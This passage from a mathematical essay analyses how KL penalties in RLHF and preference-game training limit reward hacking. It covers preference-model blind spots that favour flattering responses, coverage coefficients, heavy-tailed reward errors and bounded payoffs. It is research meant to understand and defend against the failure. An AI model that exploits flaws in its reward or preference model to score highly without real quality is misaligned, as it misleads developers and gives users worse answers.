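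The example also lets us check the identity. In the true game, training divides the odds of g by e^(1/(2τ)), so the log-odds of g under π̂ and π* differ by 1/τ. If m* is the share of g in π*, the sum of the two KL divergences is (m − m*)/τ. Multiplying by τ shows that the win rate is overstated by m − m*, and adding up the errors directly gives the same number. As τ falls, the sum of the divergences grows faster than τ shrinks, so the overstatement rises towards 1. The bound for uniformly small errors is uninformative here because the largest error is 1.

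Milder errors in P̂ follow the same pattern. If P̂ prefers g to an ordinary response with probability 1/2 + a, the odds of g grow by a factor of e^(a/τ). Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's responses are flattering, that P̂ prefers a flattering response to a plain one 80% of the time, and that people are indifferent. At τ = 0.1 the odds grow twentyfold, and about 51% of the trained policy's responses are flattering. Under P̂ this policy beats the reference policy 64% of the time, but its true win rate is 50%. A developer who only asks whether people prefer the new policy would therefore find a tie. Whether the change is harmless depends on effects of flattery that this comparison doesn't measure.

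Munos and colleagues mention that one advantage of optimizing preferences directly is the potential to avoid reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. The game may remove distortions caused by forcing preferences into a single score, but it does not protect against errors in the preferences themselves.

The robust method that Ahmed and colleagues propose would not easily protect against a blind spot either. It lets an adversary alter the preference model, provided that the KL divergences between the new and old win probabilities, summed over all pairs of responses, stay within a limit. Changing one comparison from a 99% win to a 1% win adds 4.5 nats to the sum, and correcting the blind spot would require such a change for every pairing of a response in g with an ordinary response. A limit high enough to allow this would also let the adversary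 reverse a great many sound comparisons, and the policy would have to guard against all of those reversals. The method is better suited to small errors of the fragile-consensus kind, where moving a win probability from 51% to 49% adds less than a thousandth of a nat.

### Errors that are small on average

The largest error in any comparison is a strict measure, and developers cannot find it by testing. They fit P̂ to a sample of comparisons, which controls the average error over pairs like those in the sample. Munos and colleagues argue that an ideal preference model, unlike a reward model, would not depend on which policy produced the data. They add that when data is limited, the model's accuracy still depends on how much data there is near the responses being compared. This fits the view of Ye and colleagues that such models are only locally accurate.

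Suppose, then, that P̂ is accurate on average over pairs of responses drawn from π_ref. Let ε₂ be the root-mean-square error on such pairs, that is, the square root of the average of E(y, y')². The aim is a lower bound on the true win rate of π̂ against the reference policy. Begin with

P(π̂ ≻ π_ref) = P̂(π̂ ≻ π_ref) − E(π̂, π_ref).

The first term on the right is at least 1/2 + τ · KL(π̂, π_ref), as in the derivation of the KL bound.

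The second term is an average over responses from π̂, but ε₂ describes errors on responses from π_ref. To convert one average into the other, weight each reference response y by its density ratio π̂(y)/π_ref(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E(π̂, π_ref) ≤ √C · ε₂,

where C is the average of the squared density ratio over responses from π_ref. This is the same number as the average of the plain density ratio over responses from π̂. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call it a coverage coefficient, a term from the theory of learning from fixed datasets. It equals 1 if π̂ and π_ref are identical, and it is large if π̂ often gives responses that π_ref rarely gives.

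At the equilibrium no density ratio exceeds e^(1/τ), so C cannot exceed it either, and √C is at most e^(1/(2τ)). The true win rate is therefore bounded by

P(π̂ ≻ π_ref) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π̂, π_ref) − e^(1/(2τ)) · ε₂.

This bound exists for every τ above zero and every preference model, but it protects a developer only when the last term is small. A win rate is at least zero anyway, and the first two terms add up to at most 1. The bound is therefore empty whenever the last term reaches 1, which happens if

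τ ≤ 1 / ( 2 · log(1/ε₂) ).

With a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points, the bound is empty for every τ up to 0.22. This threshold falls to 0.11 with an error of one point and to 0.072 with an error of a tenth of a point. A useful guarantee needs more than a non-empty bound, so the table shows how small ε₂ must be for errors to reduce the win rate by at most 10 points.

| τ | Factor e^(1/(2τ)) | Largest ε₂ that costs at most 10 points |
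|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 points |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 150 | 0.07 points |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 0.0005 points |
| 0.008 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ points |

At τ = 1 or 0.5, a good preference model could plausibly meet the requirement for ordinary prompts. At τ = 0.1, its error would have to be below a tenth of a percentage point, and at the lower values in the table, no model fitted to human choices could come close to meeting the requirement. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a guarantee for learning from new comparisons that has a similar weakness, because its bound on the total shortfall during training contains the factor e^(1/τ).

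An exponential in a bound may only reflect a loose proof, so we compare the bound with the blind spot. Errors occur there only when one response comes from g and the other does not, so ε₂ = √(2q(1 − q)), which is 0.14 percentage points for q = 10⁻⁶. P̂ is very accurate by any average measure on reference responses, but at τ = 0.036 the trained policy truly wins only 25% of the time against π_ref.

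In this case, the factor e^(1/(2τ)) is about a million at the half-mass point, far above the actual √C of 500. But because the factor is exponential in 1/τ, the bound is much tighter as a statement about τ. For ε₂ = 0.14 points, the bound becomes vacuous at τ = 0.076, and the blind spot takes half of the output at τ = 0.036. A developer who followed the bound would use about twice the penalty strength at which this failure occurs, which is not an excessive margin.

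The bound is fairly close to the true overstatement if we use the actual value of C instead of its upper limit. The error term √C · ε₂ is then 0.71, and the true overstatement against π_ref is 0.50. Subtracting 0.71 from the 75% win rate under P̂ leaves a guaranteed win rate of 4%, which is valid but too low to be reassuring.

### Why the KL divergence misses rare responses

Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent a policy from exploiting a model fitted to a fixed dataset. They make the case mainly for reward models, but the mismatch they identify also affects preference games. The harm from average error grows with the density ratio, through C, while the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. Moving half of the probability to a class that had one chance in a million raises C from 1 to 250,000 and the KL divergence from 0 to 6.2 nats. At τ = 0.036,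 the resulting penalty is equivalent to 22 points of win rate. The policy gains 25 points under P̂, so the penalty does not prevent the move.

They propose a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which grows in proportion to C − 1. Its effect on the blind spot is easy to calculate. Suppose that each player pays τ · (C − 1) in place of the KL penalty. At the equilibrium, a small shift of probability between g and the ordinary responses must bring no gain. The win rates of the two classes still differ by 1/2, and the derivative of the new penalty is 2τ times the density ratio, so

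density ratio of g − density ratio of ordinary responses = 1/(4τ).

With this penalty, the probability of blind-spot responses grows linearly in 1/τ instead of exponentially. A class of responses with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy rises to about 8 in a million at τ = 0.036 and about 32 in a million at τ = 0.008. But the penalty holds back rare responses that people really do prefer just as firmly. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, the trained policy would still almost never give it. A KL penalty of the same strength would let that answer dominate, for the same reason that it lets blind-spot responses dominate.

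### What a developer can measure

Of the two quantities in the average-error bound, the coverage coefficient C is much easier to estimate because it requires no human judgement. A developer can sample responses from the trained policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under π_ref, and average these density ratios. In the blind-spot example, the ratio would be about 500,000 for half of the responses, so a handful of samples would reveal it.

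The error ε₂ is much harder to estimate. Suppose the developer tests P̂ on 10,000 pairs of reference responses before training, and each response has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from g. There is then a 98% chance that no pair contains a response from g, in which case the test would miss the blind spot. Testing P̂ on more reference responses is inefficient, because it takes about half a million pairs to expect one that includes a response from g.

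After training, the same blind spot is easy to find because half of the policy's responses come from it. If people compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, they will prefer the trained policy's response about 25 times, while P̂ predicts 75.

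## What happens when the penalty becomes very weak or very strong?

As the penalty strength τ approaches zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the unregularized game, and the reference policy only breaks ties between policies that are equally preferred. As τ grows, the equilibrium approaches the reference policy, and the game reduces to maximizing a scalar reward. The derivations here use the true preference P and its regularized equilibrium π*. They also hold for a preference model P̂, but the win rates are then those predicted by P̂.

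### How much a rival can win

No rival does better than 1/2 against π* after penalties. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P(π' ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ τ · [ KL(π', π_ref) − KL(π*, π_ref) ].

A rival policy beats π* with probability at most 1/2 + τd, where d is the number of nats by which the rival's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds that of π*. When d = 2, the rival wins at most 70% of the time at τ = 0.1 and at most 51.6% at τ = 0.008. When d is greater than 1/(2τ), the bound exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the rival.

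By Kang's identity, the rival's exact margin is the right-hand side minus τ · KL(π', π*), so the bound is loose for rivals that differ a lot from π*.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a closely related result in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If the penalty is replaced by a rule that neither player may go further from π_ref than π* does, π* is still an equilibrium. This follows from the bound, because its right-hand side is zero or negative for every rival within that distance. A KL penalty thus acts like a hard limit on distance, except that the developer sets τ rather than the limit itself, which depends on the preferences.

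### The weak limit

If the set of responses is finite, any rival that uses only responses in the support of the reference policy π_ref (those with probability above zero) is a finite distance from π_ref. The right-hand side of the bound therefore goes to zero with τ. In the limit, no such rival wins more than half the time, which is the definition of an unregularized equilibrium on that support.

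How small τ must be depends on p_min, the reference probability of the least likely response. No policy on the support of π_ref has a KL divergence from π_ref greater than log(1/p_min), so no rival's margin exceeds τ · log(1/p_min). *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) has a similar result for games with many moves and an entropy penalty, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. In that result, the weight of the penalty bounds the distance between the regularized and unregularized equilibria.

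For a language model, this general guarantee is very weak. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, is about 6,900 nats from the reference policy. To keep every rival's margin below one percentage point by this argument, τ would have to be below about 0.0000015. The equilibrium can get close to its limit at much larger values of τ, as it does in the cycle below.

When there are several unregularized equilibria, the limit is the one closest to π_ref in KL divergence. To see this, let σ be any unregularized equilibrium on the support. Since σ never loses, its margin against π* is at least zero, and putting σ in place of π' in the bound gives

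KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ KL(σ, π_ref).

This holds for every τ above zero, so it also holds in the limit. In a constant-sum game, only one equilibrium can be closest to the reference policy. If two were tied, any mixture of them would also be an equilibrium, and it would be closer still because KL divergence is strictly convex.

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tests a more general form of this rule on small games whose equilibria are all known. One is Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player can bluff with a jack at any rate from zero to one third and still play an equilibrium strategy. Across 75 reference policies in five games, the rule predicted the selected strategy with an average error of 0.012 in probability. In Kuhn poker, a policy that started by bluffing 5% of the time, with a reference policy at 30%, ended at 30%. With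 the two values swapped, it ended at 5%, so the reference policy determined the final bluffing rate regardless of the starting point.

The limit was harder to reach with a fixed reference policy that was not an equilibrium. As Leal lowered the penalty strength from 2.0 to 0.35, the bluffing probability fell from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the predicted 0.152. At 0.25, training became unstable and the probability fell to 0.041. These numbers depend on poker's payoffs and don't translate into values of τ for a preference game, but they show that an algorithm can fail before the equilibrium it is meant to find reaches its limit.

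### What the reference policy still decides

Suppose a question has many correct answers that differ only in wording, and people are indifferent between them but always prefer them to incorrect answers. Any mixture of correct answers is then an unregularized equilibrium, including a policy that always uses the same wording. The closest one to π_ref is π_ref with the incorrect answers removed and the correct ones kept in the same relative proportions, so it keeps all the variety of wording among π_ref's correct answers. If 1% of π_ref's answers are correct, this policy is 4.6 nats away from π_ref.

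This only works if the ties are exact, and a learned preference model rarely produces exact ties. If P̂ prefers one particular wording to each of the others 51% of the time, the only unregularized equilibrium is to always use that wording. With the penalty, the equilibrium odds of this wording relative to the other correct ones are its odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(0.01/τ). At τ = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so the policy still varies its wording. At τ = 0.001 the factor is about 22,000, so a wording that makes up a thousandth of the reference policy's correct answers makes up 96% of them at equilibrium. The reference policy also breaks near-ties, but only while τ is large compared with the differences in win rate.

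The restriction to the support also remains however small τ becomes. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, and Zhang and colleagues use a similar restriction in their definitions, letting players choose only among policies on a given support. This restriction excludes very little in a language model, because the usual final layer gives every token a positive probability. Every sequence of tokens is therefore on the support unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens.

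Neither of these remaining effects protects against a response that P̂ wrongly prefers to every other. As the penalty goes to zero, the probability of that response approaches 1, however rare it was under π_ref.

### The strong limit

For large τ, start from the logarithmic form of the equilibrium:

log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = KL(π*, π_ref) + ( P(y ≻ π*) − 1/2 )/τ.

The KL term is at most 1/(8τ²), so it vanishes faster than 1/τ. The policy π* itself differs from π_ref only by an amount of order 1/τ, so replacing P(y ≻ π*) with P(y ≻ π_ref) also causes an error of order 1/τ² on the right-hand side. To first order in 1/τ, then,

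π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · [ 1 + ( P(y ≻ π_ref) − 1/2 )/τ ].

These probabilities add up to 1, because responses from π_ref beat π_ref half the time on average. The leading-order approximation, π* ≈ π_ref, also holds in games with many moves. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) proves that the policies in such games tend to their reference policies as the penalty grows.

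The formula no longer contains the opponent's policy. The best reply to π_ref has the same first-order expansion, where the best reply is the policy that maximizes the scalar reward r(y) = P(y ≻ π_ref) with a KL penalty of the same strength. Under a strong penalty, playing the game therefore amounts to replying to the reference policy. Cycles no longer have any effect, because a scalar reward ranks all responses.

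Gölz and colleagues connect these targets to voting theory. The Borda rule ranks options by their average win rate. As the penalty vanishes, RLHF moves towards the Borda winner, while the preference game moves towards a maximal lottery. Under a strong penalty, the preference game also follows a Borda ranking, with win rates measured against responses from the reference policy.

The expansion lets us estimate how much a strong penalty limits the equilibrium policy. Let V be the variance of P(y ≻ π_ref) over the reference policy's own responses. The equilibrium policy gains about V/τ in win rate against π_ref, and its KL divergence from π_ref is about V/(2τ²) nats. If the win rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, V is 0.04, so the gain is about 4 points at τ = 1 and 0.8 points at τ = 5.

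With a strong penalty, the policy keeps most of the reference policy's faults along with its good habits. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses have a fault that makes them lose every comparison with a response that lacks it, and all other comparisons are even. At τ = 5, the fault still appears in 4.5% of the equilibrium policy's responses, and at τ = 1, in 3.1%. A weaker penalty of τ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.04%.

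Training on P̂ gives a more favourable result for errors. Putting the first-order formula for P̂ into the true win rate gives

P(π̂ ≻ π_ref) ≈ 1/2 + Cov( P̂(y ≻ π_ref), P(y ≻ π_ref) )/τ,

where the covariance is over responses from π_ref. With a strong enough penalty, training improves the policy whenever P̂ and people's preferences are positively correlated on ordinary responses. P̂ need not be accurate on every response. A blind spot with reference probability q changes the covariance only by an amount of order q, so a rare one hardly matters.

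### One cycle at both ends

Take the earlier cycle, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁ two times in three, now with a reference policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the equilibrium probabilities. The fixed-point formula then becomes two equations:

log( p₂/p₃ ) = (1 − 3p₁)/(6τ)

log( p₁/p₃ ) = log 8 + (3p₂ − 1)/(6τ).

As τ goes to zero, the right-hand sides stay finite only if p₁ and p₂ approach 1/3, so the solution approaches the even split. The table gives the solutions for several penalty strengths. The last column is the win rate of the most successful rival. In every row but the last, that rival always answers y₃.

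| τ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL from π_ref, in nats | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 61.7% |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.089 | 0.113 | 0.001 | 61.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 59.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.132 | 0.419 | 0.38 | 55.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.402 | 0.49 | 51.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.290 | 0.372 | 0.51 | 50.8% |
| approaching 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.51 | 50% |

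Under a strong penalty, the policy moves probability from y₂ to y₃. Against the reference policy, which mostly answers y₁, y₃ wins 61.7% of the time, y₂ wins 38.3% and y₁ wins exactly half. The expansion therefore lowers the probability of y₂, raises that of y₃ by the same amount and leaves y₁ unchanged. It is accurate at τ = 1, where it predicts a probability of 0.088 for y₂. At τ = 0.1 it predicts a negative probability for y₂, because τ is smaller than the 0.117 gap between y₂'s win rate and one half.

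The cycle returns at weaker penalties. Once y₃ is common, y₂ becomes valuable because it beats y₃, and the share of y₂ climbs from 0.067 back to a third. The share of y₃ peaks at about 0.42 and then falls. A developer who saw only the policies at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 would conclude that training eliminates y₂.

A policy optimized only against π_ref never makes this turn. It gives y₃ 56% of the time at τ = 0.05, 98% of the time at τ = 0.02, and always in the limit as τ approaches 0. In that limit, it beats the reference policy 61.7% of the time but loses to y₂ two times in three. The even split ties with every policy, including the reference policy.

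Munos and colleagues compared a summarization model trained by self-play with one trained only as a best reply to the reference policy. With the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge, the self-play model won 78.9% of comparisons against the other model. It also did better against the reference policy, winning 98.3% of comparisons, while the other model won 94.3%. Cyclic preferences would not explain this second difference, because the other model was trained only against the reference policy.

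In this example, the policy is only 0.51 nats from π_ref even in the weak-penalty limit, so a weak penalty is not dangerous in itself. It becomes dangerous when P̂ incorrectly favors something far from the reference policy.

### Which equilibrium to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether the regularized equilibrium is the right goal or a distorted version of the unregularized one. Liu and colleagues hold the second view. They say the goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any competitor, which the regularized equilibrium doesn't guarantee. They describe the KL terms as an aid to stable training.

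Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with a cycle of three responses: y_b beats y_a 90% of the time, y_c beats y_b 90% of the time, and y_a beats y_c 80% of the time. The unregularized equilibrium gives y_a and y_c probability 4/11 each and y_b 3/11. INPO, an algorithm that keeps a fixed reference policy, settled on a different policy, and rivals kept a constant advantage over that policy however long INPO ran. Three algorithms without a fixed reference policy did worse, circling away from the equilibrium and never settling. Liu and colleagues' method reached the equilibrium by replacing the reference policy during training.

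Their view is standard in the study of board and card games. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) explains that a KL penalty changes the game's equilibrium according to the reference policy, and that algorithms recover a true equilibrium by gradually weakening the penalty or letting the reference policy follow the trained one. Leal found that when neither is done, the two players' best replies gain 0.08 to 0.25 in total if the reference policy is away from the equilibria, and practically nothing if it is already an equilibrium. Likewise, in preference games, a reference policy that no rival beats remains the equilibrium at every τ.

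In poker, however, the rules fix the payoffs, while in a preference game for a language model they are estimated. This is the main argument for keeping the penalty in the goal. The regularized equilibrium gives up a guarantee only against rivals further from π_ref, and that guarantee means little if P̂ is least reliable there. Training to obtain the guarantee may also move the policy itself into that region.

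KL divergence is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. The policy that always gives the same 60-token response is about 60 nats from the reference policy, even though annotators may have judged hundreds of responses like it. The penalty increases when a policy loses variety as well as when it produces new kinds of response, and only the second has much to do with the reliability of P̂. So part of what Liu and colleagues call a loss is a real loss.

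Tiapkin and colleagues aim for the regularized equilibrium because they want a model that follows preferences and stays close to, for example, an instruction-following model. Their method limits drift with a fixed reference policy and keeps training stable with a second anchor, a recent version of the trained policy. The second anchor already provides stability, so their choice to keep the fixed one weakens the argument that the penalty is only a training aid.

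There is also a guarantee about how well the regularized equilibrium serves people on average. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter b for how strongly utility differences affect the choice. With enough comparisons, the regularized equilibrium achieves at least a fraction

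(2/b) · (1 − e^(−b))/(1 + e^(−b))

of the highest average utility that any policy no further from π_ref can reach. For b = 1, where a person picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 about 73% of the time, the fraction is 92%. For b = 5, where the choice is almost certain, it is 39%. They also show that no method can promise more if each person contributes only one comparison.

The fraction does not depend on the reference policy or the penalty strength, and it still holds when the penalty is zero. Halpern and colleagues consider policies that may move equally far to be the relevant comparison, and by that standard the penalty causes no loss. The standard is generous when the penalty is strong, because at τ = 1 the equilibrium is compared only with policies within an eighth of a nat of π_ref, and all of those may be poor.

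There are also practical reasons to prefer the regularized target. Liu and colleagues prove a convergence rate for their inner algorithm. With exact updates and the largest step size the proof allows, the bound on the remaining KL divergence halves about every 70 steps at τ = 0.1, but only about every 11,000 steps at τ = 0.008. Noise in the estimated win rates adds to the difficulty. For the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, the bound on the error that remains after long training is proportional to 1/τ² at a fixed learning rate, so a penalty ten times weaker makes the bound a hundred times larger.

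Win rates under the preference model used in training cannot settle the disagreement, because they are higher with a weaker penalty whether or not P̂ is right. Most of the comparisons between language models that Liu and colleagues report use such win rates. They deliberately trained and judged the policies with the same preference oracle, an average of two reward models. This was a fair test of whether their method solves the game better, but not of whether people would prefer the solution.

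## How does this compare with the KL penalty on a scalar reward?

The KL penalty works in much the same way in RLHF as in a preference game if the reward is bounded, but a learned reward usually isn't. A win probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a reward model can give a response any score, and a high enough score outweighs any penalty. Bounded payoffs therefore rule out some failures that an unbounded reward allows, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting a blind spot.

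### A reward between 0 and 1

Both training targets multiply each response's probability under π_ref by an exponential factor. In the game the exponent is a win rate divided by τ, and in RLHF it is a reward divided by β. Suppose that the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The policy π that maximizes average reward minus β · KL(π, π_ref) does at least as well as π_ref, which pays no penalty, so

β · KL(π, π_ref) ≤ (average reward under π) − (average reward under π_ref) ≤ 1.

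The KL divergence is therefore at most 1/β, and by the exponential formula no density ratio exceeds e^(1/β). The game has the same limit on the density ratio, with τ in place of β, but its limit on the KL divergence is half as large, 1/(2τ). This is because the equilibrium policy beats its opponent with probability 1/2, so moving away from π_ref can have raised its win probability by at most 1/2.

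Small errors also have the same effect in both. If the reward is never wrong by more than ε, the trained policy scores at most ε²/(2β) below the best achievable value of the true objective. The corresponding bound in the game is ε²/(2τ).

So most of the protection comes from the range of the payoffs, and the second player adds only a factor of two. For a reward with a range of width R, the limits become R/β and e^(R/β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the first. This gap has no upper limit, and when p is near 0 or 1, a small error in p can produce a large error in the gap. If people prefer one response 99% of the time and the model estimates 99.9%, the win probability is off by 0.9 percentage points, but the reward gap is off by 2.3.

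### One blind spot under both penalties

The blind spot g from earlier is a rare class of responses to which the preference model assigns probability p of beating ordinary ones, although people don't prefer them. The game multiplies the odds of g by e^((p − 1/2)/τ). A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the same probabilities multiplies those odds by e^(log(p/(1 − p))/β), or (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The table compares these factors at two pairs of penalty strengths. The weak pair is β = 0.05 and τ = 0.008, the τ value Munos and colleagues used in their summarization experiments.

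| p | Game, τ = 0.008 | Reward, β = 0.05 | Game, τ = 0.1 | Reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 270,000 | 3,300 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 20 | 32 |
| 0.94 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ | 81 | 970 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10³⁹ | 134 | 97,500 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | unlimited | 148 | unlimited |

With the weak pair, the game amplifies the blind spot more than the reward does when p is below about 0.94. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, well below that threshold, so the game with τ = 0.008 is more exploitable than the reward for errors of this size.

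This is partly an effect of units. Near an even split, the log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability, so a game with strength τ has the same effect on near-ties as RLHF with β = 4τ. So τ = 0.008 corresponds to β = 0.032, a weaker penalty than β = 0.05. The right-hand pair in the table uses this matching. The two methods agree on near-ties but diverge as preferences get stronger, and at p = 0.99 the reward amplifies the blind spot about 700 times more than the game does.

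The last row gives the cap on the game's factor. As in the earlier blind-spot example, the cap keeps very rare classes rare at τ = 0.1 but is far too high to do so at τ = 0.008.

### Why near-certain preferences weaken the penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the way RLHF transforms preferences. They consider a family of objectives in which a policy π faces a fixed opponent μ and maximizes

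average of Ψ( P(y ≻ y') ) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where y comes from π, y' comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ( P(y ≻ y') ) is r(y) − r(y'), so the objective is the one that RLHF maximizes.

The log-odds give heavy weight to improvements near certainty. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. If everyone prefers y to y', the reward gap is infinite, and the best policy never gives y', however strong the penalty is. Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to deterministic.

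Small samples can make preferences look deterministic when they are not. If people prefer y to y' 80% of the time and a developer collects three comparisons of the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y, making the estimated preference 1. With a single comparison per pair, the estimate is always 0 or 1.

RLHF avoids the worst of this because its reward model underfits the data. The ideal reward gap for a unanimous pair is infinite, but a real network learns a finite one, especially when trained with regularization. Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial for keeping the policy near π_ref. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it loses this protection. For a pair that annotators labelled once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy shifts the odds further towards the chosen response, and it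 never reaches a minimum.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The optimal policy is then the best reply to μ in the preference game, with the same exponential formula, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives. To reach it from a fixed dataset, IPO minimizes a squared error for each labelled pair:

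( log-odds shift towards the chosen response − 1/(2τ) )²,

where the shift is measured from π_ref. This loss does have a stopping point. At τ = 0.1 the target shift is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148, the same factor as in the last row of the table. If annotators compare a pair many times and split 80 to 20, the opposing targets average out to a shift of 3 and a factor of 20, again as in the table.

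For a two-class blind spot, the gap between the two classes' win rates is p − 1/2 against every opponent, so IPO amplifies the blind spot by the same factor as the game does, whatever μ is. Playing for an equilibrium instead of against a fixed opponent gives no extra protection here, but it makes a difference when preferences are cyclic, because the gaps between win rates then depend on the opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the influence of the sampling distribution μ from that of the reference policy. Munos and colleagues add that an online version of IPO, which draws new responses during training, approximates the equilibrium of the game.

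### Heavy-tailed rewards

A reward model that occasionally gives enormous scores can make the KL penalty ineffective, even if it isn't certain about any pair. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the sum of true utility and an error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) as x grows.

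Their main theorem says that if the reward of responses from π_ref is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M, however high, and any distance, however small, some policy within that distance of π_ref has an average reward above M. The proof constructs one. Take all responses with a reward above a threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Each is worth at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

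(c/t) · log( (c/t) / (reference probability of a reward above t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t increases.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 10,000, the new policy raises a one-in-a-trillion event to one in a thousand. This adds 10 to the average reward and about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), a gain of 10 would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

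The policy earns an arbitrarily high reward, but its true utility barely differs from that of the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is light-tailed under π_ref, its average cannot change much while the KL divergence is tiny.

The theorem needs few assumptions. Each token must extend the text in a predictable way, and the reward must depend only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF. The error need not be independent of utility. But the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that with a fixed penalty strength, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence without limit, and utility might then rise too. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target. Once the average reward is already very large, making the hacked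 responses more extreme raises it further with the least added divergence, but lowers quality elsewhere.

For light-tailed errors they have a positive result. If the error is independent of utility, both are light-tailed, utility has no upper limit and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which utility is normally distributed and the error is zero on average at every level of utility, but varies only where utility lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the highest rewards then come from that middle range. (They state that average utility tends to 0 under heavy selection. By direct calculation it tends to 1, since selection still favours the top of the range, but either way it stops improving.)

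They also measured the tails of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the small model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for strings with the highest possible Starling score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Such a small gain for so much divergence is very different from what the theorem describes. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the researchers measured the tails of the reward, so the tails of the error can only be inferred.

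### What bounded payoffs prevent

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, and the game's payoffs are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy's win rate against any fixed opponent differs from that of π_ref by at most

√( KL(π, π_ref)/2 ).

The limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and about 1 point at 0.0003 nats. It holds for both P̂ and people's true preferences, so a policy very close to π_ref can't be much better or worse than π_ref by either measure.

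The blind-spot failure happens further from π_ref, at 6.2 nats in the earlier one-in-a-million example. At that distance the inequality gives a limit above 100%, so it excludes nothing. The damage also differs, because the heavy-tailed policy is only useless, whereas the blind-spot policy loses three out of four comparisons to the model it replaced.

The preference game bounds each comparison before averaging, so no single response can contribute more than one win. Kwa and colleagues consider applying a bounded function such as σ after averaging the reward, which makes matters worse. The average reward can still be enormous when the policy has almost no KL divergence from π_ref. Once the function is close to its maximum, the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the penalty, so every near-optimal policy is close to π_ref and gains almost no utility.

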